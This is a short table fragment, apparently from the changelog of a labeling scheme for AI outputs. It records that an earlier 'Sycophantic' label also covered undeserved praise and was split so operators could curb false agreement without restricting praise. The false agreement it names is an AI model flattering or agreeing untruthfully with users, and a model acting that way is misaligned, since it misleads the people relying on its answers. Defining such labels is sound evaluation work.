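| Predecessor | "Sycophantic", version 1, which also covered undeserved praise; the labeler reread all old passages with that label |
| Reason for change | Operators needed to prevent false agreement without also restricting praise |
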